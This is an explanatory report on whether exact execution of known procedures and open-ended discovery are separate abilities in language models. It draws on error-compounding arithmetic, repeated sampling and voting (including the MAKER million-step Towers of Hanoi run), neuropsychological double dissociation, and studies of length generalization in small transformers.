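# Whether exact execution of known procedures and open-ended discovery are separate capabilities in AI models

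## The two abilities and what would show that they are separate

Procedural fidelity is an AI model's ability to carry out a known, fully specified procedure correctly over many steps. Open-ended discovery is its ability to produce a new and valid solution, method or result when nobody has supplied a procedure for reaching it. An ordinary computer program follows its instructions exactly and discovers nothing unless its programmer built in a way to search. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, have a less predictable mixture of the two abilities. Researchers disagree about whether the abilities improve together, whether a model can be good at one and poor at the other, or whether they are one ability under different conditions.

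In October 2026 Anthropic published a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a logic problem that gives a list of conditions, each on three variables, and asks whether some choice of true and false values meets them all. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind much of the theory of hard problems, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal research model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (words or fragments of words) in the process. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that Alibaba's model Qwen3-32B almost always got the first addition in a running total right, but kept the total correct through 15 additions in fewer than half of its attempts.

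The comparison between the two models is unfair because Qwen3-32B is small and had to answer at once, without writing out its working. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave three newer models a starting number and a list of amounts to add or subtract. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra had not broken down by 320 amounts, the longest list tested, and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached its limit at 276. But Dai and Fan also found that even the newest models fail at a simpler task, counting identical items in a row, when the row is long enough. Claude Fable 5 answered correctly, apart from a few slips, up to 317 items, and then failed within a narrow range of lengths. Across 205 models, the median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627, whereas a person with a pencil has no such limit.

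### Language models and the words for them

A language model learns by repeatedly guessing the next word of a text, and its guesses improve as it trains on more text. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows this process on a small scale, using a model trained on a million written-out solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The trained model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards, including boards that were not in its training data, but failed on a board that was one move from finished. Only about one random board in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution, so the training had included almost none. Researchers call this unevenness jagged intelligence. Comparisons of "easy" and "hard" tasks therefore need care, because a task that is easy for a person can be hard for a model that has had little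 training on similar tasks.

A thinking model is a language model with extra training in writing out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts to make similar ones more likely. Success can be judged by a verifier, which is anything that can reliably check a proposed answer, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for mathematics. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a search engine.

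### What belongs to each ability

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) isolates procedural fidelity by using a task that requires no ingenuity. Each prompt gives a model two numbers and a list of arithmetic steps. For example, the model might have to add the numbers, subtract the second number from the result, and then divide what remains by the second number. The last step specifies which value to return. Across 15 models, accuracy averaged 63% on 5-step procedures and 20% on 95-step procedures.

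Sinha and colleagues divide a task into planning, knowledge and execution, using the example of an agent that has to book a flight. Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order. In the example, the plan is to check the times, baggage allowance and reviews of each flight, apply any discounts, then choose by cost and travel time. Knowledge is information about the kinds of step and how to combine them. Execution is carrying the steps out. Procedural fidelity, then, is execution over many steps when someone has already supplied the plan and the knowledge.

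Discovery differs from planning. An agent that picks a sensible, familiar way to book a flight has planned well without discovering anything. Discovery also involves execution, since someone who finds a new algorithm has to do a lot of exact work to check whether the idea holds.

"New" also needs a definition. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, distinguished psychological creativity, which produces something new to the person who has the idea, from historical creativity, which produces something new to everyone. A student who works out a known theorem unaided has been creative only in the psychological sense. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, apply this distinction to agents that compete in machine-learning contests. They compare each solution with the agent's own earlier attempts and with the 877 to 3,747 solutions that people had published for the same contest.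 They also require a creative result to be useful as well as original, a usual requirement in psychology that they take from Runco and Jaeger. This requirement matters in practice because their agents' solutions differed more from the published ones than medal-winning humans' solutions did, but scored worse.

The psychological sense is hard to test in language models. A model has read so much that a solution that looks like its own may have been in its training text. A result that is new to history does not raise this doubt, which is one reason solved open problems matter so much in the debate. But they are rare, and researchers can't produce enough of them on demand for an experiment. Many studies therefore use problems whose solutions the experimenters have made up or withheld.

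A long new proof requires both discovery and exact execution. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, gives its length as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The proof required an argument that nobody had found before, and every step had to be valid. However, its length overstates how far a model can go without a mistake, because a proof checker rejects bad steps and whoever is writing the proof can fix them and continue.

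### Five meanings of "separate"

Calling two abilities separate can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

The claim that the two abilities are separate may mean that models fail at tasks that need only one of them while succeeding at tasks that need only the other. To show this, an experimenter needs tasks that isolate each ability. Sinha and colleagues isolate execution by giving the model the plan and the knowledge it needs. Isolating discovery is harder because the experimenter has to leave almost nothing to execute, perhaps by choosing problems whose solutions are short once found, or by letting a program do the calculating. The experimenter also needs control tasks. In Dai and Fan's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 lost count at 89 identical items but followed a chain of about 300 links from word to word, so its trouble with counting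 was not a general inability to carry out long procedures. Dai and Fan suggest that the chain was easier because each link is a distinct piece of text that the model can name and find again, whereas identical items look the same.

Separateness can also mean that training one ability does not change the other. To test this, researchers could train a model on long procedures and measure its discovery ability before and after, then do the reverse with a second copy. A result of no change would be hard to interpret, because the test might be too insensitive to detect one. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same difficulty in research on perception and compares a measure to a barometer. Some barometers respond to every change in air pressure, while others stick until someone knocks on the glass, so a steady reading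 proves steady pressure only on the first kind. Similarly, a discovery test that nearly every model fails will show no change after training, whatever the training did.

One statistical approach is to compare scores across many models. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on all of them, a single dimension, called a general factor, accounts for most of the differences between models. If fidelity and discovery are separate abilities, scores on fidelity tests would still cluster together after controlling for the general factor, and so would scores on discovery tests. Bhushan and colleagues cite a roughly similar finding from a benchmark named AGC-Bench, in which creativity formed a factor separable from general reasoning across 83 models.

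A sample that runs from tiny models to the largest will tend to make any two abilities look like one, because the large models are better at nearly everything. When Dai and Fan had 16 varied models count 11 kinds of sequence, differences between the models accounted for 77% of the variation in the models' counting limits, and the kind of sequence accounted for 6%. Among six models of similar capacity, the shares were 39% and 30%.

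The two abilities may also improve at different rates. Dai and Fan report a contrast of this kind, in which the median counting limit rose 1.6-fold across release years while context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) grew about 80-fold. Comparing fidelity and discovery would require measuring each ability the same way across several generations of models. The choice of units would also need to be justified. The share of single steps a model gets right and the number of steps it completes before an error can give very different impressions of the same progress, and there is no agreed unit for discovery.

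In the last and most practical sense, the two abilities are separate if one is available from outside the model and the other is not. An agent that can write and run a short program doesn't need to add up numbers itself, and one line of code would count Dai and Fan's identical items. They switched tools off, so the limits they found apply to models working alone. The relevant evidence is a comparison of the same model with and without the tool. There is no equally obvious tool for discovery. A verifier can reject wrong ideas, which makes it worthwhile to try many, but the right idea still has to be among them. Programs also can't take over every procedure. Some, such as reading through a thousand documents and noting exceptions, require judgment at each step.

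### Double dissociation

Psychologists have long had to work out from behaviour alone how many abilities a mind has. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues for adapting to AI the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. Neuropsychology, the study of how brain injuries affect the mind, has a method that closely fits this report's question.

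Suppose an injury to one region of the brain impairs a patient's performance on task X but not on task Y. Neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, warns against concluding from it that X and Y depend on different mental operations, because one task may simply be easier than the other. If both tasks use the same resource and X needs more of it, a moderate loss of that resource will impair X first. Suppose a second patient, with an injury elsewhere, fails at Y but manages X. Difficulty cannot explain both patients, since X would have to be both harder and easier than Y. Together they form a double dissociation, a concept that Damasceno credits to Hans-Lukas Teuber. In memory, for example, the left temporal lobe usually handles verbal material such as lists of words, and the right handles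 faces, places and abstract designs.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* turns the reasoning into a short proof. Suppose that C and D, the scores on two tasks, depend only on a single quantity p, and that neither score ever falls as p rises. If C is lower in condition 1 than in condition 2, then p must be lower in condition 1. If D is higher in condition 1, then p must be higher there. Both cannot be true, so no single quantity of this kind can explain that pair of results. For AI models, C could be a score for procedural fidelity, D a score for discovery, p general ability, and the conditions two courses of training. If one course produced the better executor and the other the better discoverer, general ability could not be the whole explanation.

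The proof requires weaker assumptions about the tests than a single dissociation does. As Schmidt and colleagues point out, a test may sometimes fail to register a change in what it measures, provided that its scores do not systematically move in the wrong direction.

The 3-SAT algorithm and the lost running total fall well short of this standard. They come from different models under different conditions, and even within one model they would show only a single dissociation, discovery without exact execution. A pocket calculator shows the reverse, since it executes perfectly and discovers nothing, but it only confirms the undisputed point that machines in general can have one ability without the other, and whether language models can is still an open question.

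*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that used this method on six such models. The researchers identified the artificial neurons that mattered most for particular kinds of task and then disabled them. Disabling language neurons lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks of other kinds by less than 0.5%. The damaged models made grammatical errors but still reasoned largely as before. When the researchers disabled neurons for physical reasoning instead, the models wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions. Neither language nor physical reasoning is the same as fidelity or discovery, so the result is more relevant to the method than to whether fidelity and discovery are separate.

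A double dissociation rules out a single quantity, but it does not prove that the two abilities depend on separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) describes work from 1993 in which Plaut and Shallice gradually damaged artificial neural networks and obtained crossed deficits, although the networks had no separate modules. Differences in familiarity can also mislead, and they are probably a bigger problem for AI. Bhatia's puzzle model did badly on the easiest boards because its training had left them out. Similarly, two models of equal general ability could produce a perfect double dissociation simply because one had a lot of practice in long procedures and the other had a lot of practice in research problems.

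Matching the tasks carefully removes some of these doubts. Damasceno reports advice from the neuropsychologist Marilyn Jones-Gotman that tests of verbal and non-verbal memory should use sharply different material but require a similar kind of remembering. The equivalent here would be two tasks with the same subject matter, length and form of answer, where one states the method and the other leaves the model to find it.

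### Three positions

One position is that executing procedures and making discoveries depend on a single general ability. If so, failures at both have the same cause and should become less common together as models improve. If one model were better at procedures and another at discovery, the reason would be differences in the difficulty of the tasks or in how much the models had practiced them. Sinha and colleagues argue against one version of this view, which holds that a model cannot reason if it fails when a simple task is made longer.

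Others hold that the two abilities are separate. On this view, training can strengthen one while leaving the other unchanged or even weakening it, and a model's record in mathematics does not reliably predict whether it will follow a thousand-step protocol. Defenders of this view could cite the AGC-Bench result on creativity, but a double dissociation between well-matched tasks would be stronger evidence.

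The remaining position is that fidelity and discovery rely on shared abilities but have different bottlenecks. A model might have all the reasoning that both require and still fail at long procedures because small errors accumulate, or at discovery because good ideas are rare and nothing is available to recognize them. The two scores would rise together as the shared abilities improved and separate whenever someone eased one bottleneck, for instance by adding a calculator or a proof checker. Dai and Fan's hypothesis could fit this position. They propose that counting measures a distinct capacity for keeping an unwritten running summary, and they suggest that long procedures and research both need it, research because a good hypothesis has to take account of every result so far. They have not shown that either kind of work depends on this capacity.

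## The arithmetic of long exact work and of rare discovery

A long procedure fails if any step goes wrong, while a search needs only one successful attempt, so the two abilities have different bottlenecks.

### How errors compound

Suppose that a model carries out each step of a procedure correctly with probability $p$, its step accuracy. It gets two steps right with probability $p \times p$, and $t$ steps right with probability $p^t$. The horizon length is the number of steps that a model can complete without error at a stated success rate $s$. Sinha and colleagues find it by setting $p^t$ equal to $s$ and taking logarithms:

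$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At a success rate of 50%, a model with 99% step accuracy has a horizon of about 69 steps. At 99.9% step accuracy the horizon is 693 steps, and at 99.99% it is 6,931. On a test of single steps, the gain would shrink from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09, even though the horizon grew about tenfold each time. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can hide large gains on long tasks. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. If the work has to succeed 99% of the time, the model with 99% step accuracy has a horizon of one step.

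The derivation assumes that step accuracy stays constant, that errors at different steps are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, and in their experiments step accuracy fell as the task went on, which shortens the horizon. Repair lengthens it. If a model with 99% step accuracy fixed nine errors out of ten, only one step in a thousand would leave a lasting error, and its horizon would be 693 steps instead of 69.

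A similar formula once seemed to fit AI agents doing real work. METR, a research organisation, had timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how often agents completed tasks of each length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. The model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in that data, the 80% and 50% lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a similar geometric decline across 10,664 agent runs, at rates that depended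 on the task almost as much as on the model. The decline was steepest in a task where one misapplied early edit makes every later step wrong, which closely matches the formula's assumption that errors are not repaired.

By 2026 Ord had concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish this. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time on half of its tasks and 95% of the time on the other half, and that neither figure changes during a task. It would complete 51% of the 50-step tasks and 46% of the 100-step tasks. The second 50 steps look far safer than the first only because the model has already failed at nearly all the harder tasks by then. Zhao proves that if the curve declines slowly enough, error rates that rise, fall or stay constant within each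 task could all have produced it.

Running the same task several times helps show whether tasks differ in difficulty, because such differences make runs of the same task succeed or fail together. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Tasks of the same length evidently differ in difficulty, so the formula is best used as a baseline, and a long-task score alone does not give a model's step accuracy.

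### One success in many attempts

Now suppose that a model is looking for an idea, has a probability $q$ of finding it in one attempt, and has a verifier that recognizes the right answer. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-q)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If $q$ is 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 63%. The chance that all 1,000 fail is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. This is also the chance that a 1,000-step procedure succeeds when each step has a one-in-a-thousand risk of error.

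Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem is correct, usually averaged over all the problems in a test. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard way to estimate it, which is to collect more than $k$ attempts and calculate the share of all possible groups of $k$ that contain a correct one. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, 196 of the 252 possible groups of five include at least one of them, so the estimated pass@5 is 78%.

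Repeated attempts can greatly increase the share of problems a weak model solves. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave Google's small Gemma-2B model a set of competitive programming problems. It solved 0.02% of them with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. On a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt score at the time was 43%. But Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Repetition doesn't help if $q$, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is zero or too small for any practical number of attempts. These problems also had known solutions, so the results measure how often models find a correct answer and do not show that any answer was new.

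The formula overestimates success when problems differ in difficulty. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalyses attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 128 mathematics problems, on which its average success rate was 27%. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. They actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

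Verifier errors lower the ceiling further. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and one in a hundred wrong answers. If one attempt in a thousand is correct, the verifier will accept about ten wrong answers for each correct one. By Iyengar's formula, picking at random from the accepted answers then succeeds at most 9% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. Raising the ceiling to 91% would require a verifier that accepts only one in ten thousand wrong answers. The verifier has to be closer to perfect when correct ideas are rarer, which is why proof checkers are so valuable in the search for new mathematics.

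### Why one score can't show which ability failed

Most creative work needs both an idea and a long stretch of exact work to carry it out. As a simple illustration, and not a model of any real project, suppose that an attempt succeeds only if the idea is right, with probability $q$, and the model then carries out $n$ steps without error. The attempt succeeds with probability

$$q \times p^n$$

If errors are independent, the chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake, $p^n$, is 0.61 at a step accuracy of 99.9% and less than 0.01 at 99%. Two very different models can therefore get the same score.

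| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right idea ($q$) | 1% | 92% |
| Step accuracy ($p$) | 99.9% | 99% |
| Chance of completing 500 steps ($p^n$) | 61% | 0.7% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Model A rarely produces a good idea but can usually carry one out, while model B nearly always produces the right idea but rarely carries it out correctly. A benchmark that recorded only finished solutions would rank them equally, and an observer might conclude that neither could make discoveries.

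Comparisons over time have the same weakness. If a developer raised Model B's step accuracy to 99.9% and changed nothing else, its success rate would rise from 0.6% to 56%. This would look like a large gain in creativity, even though the model's ideas had not improved. So when a new model solves many more research problems than the last one, the cause may be steadier execution, better ideas, or both.

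Testing each ability separately would distinguish A from B. Given the idea, A would succeed 61% of the time and B 0.7%. With a program to do the work, A would succeed 1% of the time and B 92%. Another way to separate the abilities is to vary the number of steps. The logarithm of the success rate is $\ln q + n \ln p$, a straight line in $n$, so the slope gives the step accuracy and the intercept gives the chance of a good idea. This method needs problems whose ideas are equally hard to find but which take different numbers of steps to solve. Zhao's argument shows that unnoticed differences between short and long tasks can easily distort the slope.

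Real projects are more complicated than a product of two numbers. A failed attempt may lead to a better idea, and a check partway through may let the model fix an error without starting again. Mistakes in execution can also do more harm than the formula implies, if a botched test leads a researcher to conclude that a good idea is wrong.

If a verifier can check finished work, repeated attempts can make up for poor execution as well as for rare ideas. Model B would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. But repetition quickly becomes impractical as the work gets longer. At 5,000 steps and 99% step accuracy, about one attempt in $10^{22}$ would be free of errors. Exact work on that scale therefore requires catching errors during the procedure.

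### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D-1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. A model with 99.9% step accuracy, working without checks, would have less than one chance in $10^{455}$ of getting every move right.

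MAKER makes a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model must reply with one move and the resulting position. An ordinary program passes the new position to the next call. The rest of the history is left out, so a long record of earlier work can't degrade the model's replies.

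Because each call covers only one move, the system can afford to ask for the same move several times. It keeps asking until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. (Here $k$ is the required lead, not the number of attempts as in pass@k.) Meyerson and colleagues calculate the result for the hardest case, in which every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer. If the model gives the right answer with probability $p$, the right answer wins the vote with probability

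$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The formula comes from pairing sequences of votes. Changing every right vote to a wrong one and every wrong vote to a right one turns a sequence that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead into one that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The first sequence has $k$ more right votes and $k$ fewer wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely. All the winning and losing sequences pair up this way, so the right answer is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely to win as the wrong one.

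With a step accuracy of 99%, the odds against an error on one call are 99 to 1. If voting requires a lead of 3, the odds after voting are $99^3$ to 1, or about a million to one. Over a million steps, that gives only a 34% chance of a perfect run. A lead of 4 raises that chance to 99%. The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. For a 95% chance of success at this step accuracy, a million steps need a lead of 4 and a trillion steps need a lead of 7.

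MAKER also discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format before counting votes, because the reasoning behind them has often gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding these answers had little effect on the average error rate, because they were rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Voting has the most trouble correcting repeated errors on the same move.

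Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated step accuracy and cost for several models. OpenAI's thinking model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but the smaller gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest expected cost of the proprietary models, by thousands of dollars. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but its hosting service was less reliable. The team chose gpt-4.1-mini and a lead of 3, which required at least 3.1 million answers, and the system made every move correctly. One move took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers printed in the paper for that move, the model had read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one.

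Giving each call only one move also keeps the cost down. If each call made many moves, two answers would agree only if every move matched. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that, at 99% step accuracy, giving each call 500 moves would make the whole task more than a hundred times as expensive. With one move per call, the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves.

### Why voting does not help with rare ideas

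Under the voting formula, voting lowers accuracy when the model is wrong more often than it is right. Suppose it gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Voting until one answer leads by 3 reduces accuracy from 40% to 23%, and requiring a lead of 10 reduces it to less than 2%. When wrong votes are spread over many answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes, but it still has to be more common than any single wrong answer.

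Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this can happen even in a simple procedure. They gave models the full strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides on a single row. The models almost never made a mistake on most moves, but on a few, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time once the board was large enough, and adding votes only reinforced the error. The models usually lost or added a checker in a long block of the same colour, which resembles the trouble models have counting identical items. With one move per call, o4-mini failed on boards with more than 11 checkers of each colour. A board with 12 takes 168 moves, a tiny fraction of the number MAKER completed.

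Pushkin and Abbé improved on this by having the model predict several moves at a time from overlapping starting points, so that it could reach the same move from more than one position. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right only half the time when it began there, but reliably when it began two moves earlier. With this method, o4-mini solved boards with 13 checkers of each colour. The method worked because the model could already make the correct move under other conditions. MAKER therefore succeeded partly because no move in the Towers of Hanoi was hard enough for a wrong answer to win the vote.

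A new idea is almost by definition a rare answer, since a model that usually produced it would hardly need to search for it. Brown and colleagues studied rare correct answers using mathematics problems with known solutions. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts per problem instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when a majority vote or a scoring model chose which answer to submit, the share of problems answered correctly rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4%. The extra attempts found correct answers to harder problems, but too few per problem to change the most common answer.

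Voting treats agreement as a sign of correctness, which is reasonable when mistakes are scattered and the right answer is common. Discovery requires a verifier that can accept one correct answer after rejecting 999 wrong ones. Varied attempts help a search by raising the chance that one is right, but on a fixed step they mostly add wrong votes. MAKER therefore ran gpt-4.1-mini at a setting that made its answers nearly uniform.

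### Who supplied the plan

The main objection to treating MAKER as evidence about AI models' abilities is that people did much of the work in advance. Meyerson and colleagues wrote the strategy into every prompt, which is to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn and make the only other legal move in between. They also decided to count each move as one step and chose what information to include in each call. A short program can solve the puzzle, as they acknowledge, and MAKER's own program kept the record and counted the votes. The perfect run shows that a system containing a language model can have very high procedural fidelity, but the model itself never had to follow a long procedure.

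Meyerson and colleagues made this choice deliberately, to separate carrying out instructions from having insights about how to solve a problem. They say experiments often mix the two. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, likewise describes the result in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as flawless execution of "a known plan" and names creative reasoning as the next step. Language models asked to solve the puzzle without a strategy most often suggest the same one, so they could probably have supplied the plan themselves, though only because it is a standard solution to a famous puzzle.

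The experiment supports one version of the claim that fidelity and discovery are separate. Its designers greatly raised fidelity by adding structure around gpt-4.1-mini, but they didn't change the model, and there is no reason to expect it to have better ideas as a result. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the two abilities are separate inside a model, because the improvement came from outside it.

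Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the models divide up the task themselves. In some calls a model proposes ways to split a problem in two, in others it votes on the proposals, and this repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. On multiplication, requiring more votes raised accuracy to 100% for pairs of five-digit numbers and to 95% for pairs of six-digit numbers. Multiplication has well-known methods, so the models didn't need to invent one. In this version the voters judge proposals instead of just repeating their own answers, so they act as a kind of verifier. An unusual but better way to divide a problem could win, but only if most of the voters judged it better.

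## Small models trained from scratch: when a learned procedure extends to longer inputs

MAKER executed its procedure accurately because a program gave a language model one move at a time. Very small models make it easier to study whether training can put a reliable procedure inside a model, because researchers can train hundreds of them on a single task and then examine their internal workings. These models make no discoveries, so the experiments can help explain why exact execution fails but can't compare it with discovery.

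The standard test is length generalization, which is whether a model can perform a learned task correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training. Someone who has learned column addition on three-digit numbers can use it on thirty-digit numbers, but a model that has only fitted patterns in the lengths it saw can't, even if it answers every new question of those lengths correctly. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, describe a 2021 study in which models trained to add 15-digit numbers failed on 20-digit numbers at every size tested, from 50 million to 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Training on 30-digit numbers, however, produced models that could add 60-digit numbers.

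### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models. Each model in the study processed its input in two layers, and in each layer an attention step let every position collect information from earlier ones. The input was a list of 16 different numbers between 1 and 128 in random order, which the model had to write out from smallest to largest. The team trained 100 models on the same data in the same order, varying only the parameters' random starting values. All of them learned to sort 16 numbers perfectly.

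The 100 models had not all learned the same method. When the researchers switched off the second attention step, 74 models still sorted perfectly, while the other 26 got almost every list wrong. Only the 26 that used both steps could sort much longer lists almost without error.

The one-step models had trouble telling close numbers apart. Their attention spread over several candidates for the next number, and later parts of the network chose among them. This worked on typical lists of 16 but failed on 16 consecutive numbers. Random sampling from 1 to 128 produces such a list only about once in $10^{18}$ lists, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the fault. Close numbers are more common in longer lists. The chance that a number's immediate successor is also in the list is 12% for a list of 16, 50% for 64, and 100% when the list contains every number. In the two-step models, the first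 attention step mostly dealt with close numbers and the second with wider gaps.

A small change to the starting values determined which method a model learned. Gatmiry and colleagues normally drew both layers' starting values at a scale of 0.01. When they raised the second layer's scale to 0.013, all 100 models learned the two-step method, but none did when they raised the first layer's to 0.012 instead. This is probably because the layer with larger starting values learns faster, so a first layer that starts with larger values can solve the task before the second contributes.

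When the same team trained models to find the smallest number in a list, the one-step models extended to longer lists than the two-step models did. The two-step models made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in long lists. A learned method extends to longer inputs if the inputs it handles badly stay rare as length grows, and we can't tell from a score on short inputs whether they will.

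The horizon formula, which predicts success on long tasks from step accuracy, assumes that step accuracy is the same at every length. That assumption failed for the 74 one-step sorters, whose step accuracy was perfect on lists of 16 numbers but much lower on long lists. Fidelity can also vary among models with the same general ability, as it did among the sorters, since all 100 models had the same architecture, training data and training score.

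### Which procedures a transformer can extend

A transformer with fixed parameters can process an input of any length, so one that has learned a correct general method will keep working as inputs grow. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a model to count from one given number to another, in sequences of up to 50 numbers. It then counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. The method needs only a few rules: find the two given numbers, start with the first, add one each time, and stop at the second.

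Zhou and colleagues' explanation uses RASP, a programming language in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. RASP programs have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't repeat a step as often as a long input requires. RASP-L is a version with tighter limits on the use of positions. They conjectured that a transformer will probably extend a task to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the lengths seen.

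*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists tasks that fit the conjecture. Transformers can extend counting, sorting, finding the most common item and copying a list without repeats to longer inputs, and all of these tasks have RASP-L programs. They fail to extend addition, copying a list with repeats, and parity (deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s), none of which has a known RASP-L program. In parity, every new 1 reverses the answer, so the natural method is to go through the string updating a running result, which takes a loop. The paper addresses this by running the same layers repeatedly, more times for longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues instead rewrote the inputs and the written working until a RASP-L program existed, and transformers could then extend both parity and addition.

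A possible weakness in the conjecture is that training may not find a simple program even when one exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raised this objection, arguing that a large transformer starts as a chaotic mixture of many computations and won't necessarily learn the short program. The sorting experiment supports the objection, since sorting has a short program and 74 of 100 models still learned a method that didn't extend to longer lists. The results may conflict partly because the studies used different standards of success. Zhou and colleagues compared tasks on inputs only 10 items longer than those used in training, while Gatmiry and colleagues tested lists several times as long.

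RASP-L also lacked a full formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task had no RASP-L program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, based a precise version of the conjecture on a related language, C-RASP. Its main operation counts how many positions so far meet some condition, and a program can then compare the counts. C-RASP can't express parity, but it can check brackets nested at most four deep. The program counts opening and closing brackets, then checks that the number of openings minus the number of closings always stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0.

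Huang and colleagues proved that an idealized learner can extend what it learns to longer inputs on any task that has a C-RASP program. Given a maximum input length, the learner chooses very nearly the simplest transformer that is correct on every input up to half that length. If the maximum is large enough, that transformer is also correct on the longer inputs, up to the maximum. The theorem doesn't specify how large the maximum must be, and ordinary training doesn't search for the simplest solution in this way.

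A small difference between tasks can determine whether a transformer extends what it learned to longer inputs. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to recognize strings made only of the blocks *ab* and *bbaa*, or only of *ab* and *aabb*. A machine with a handful of internal states can check either kind. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, the transformers' accuracy on strings of up to 150 differed sharply between the two tasks. The paper gives an efficient test of whether any task of this kind has a C-RASP program, which predicted success on longer strings better than earlier classifications did. So how hard a procedure looks to a person is a poor guide to whether a transformer will extend it.

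### How long the training examples need to be

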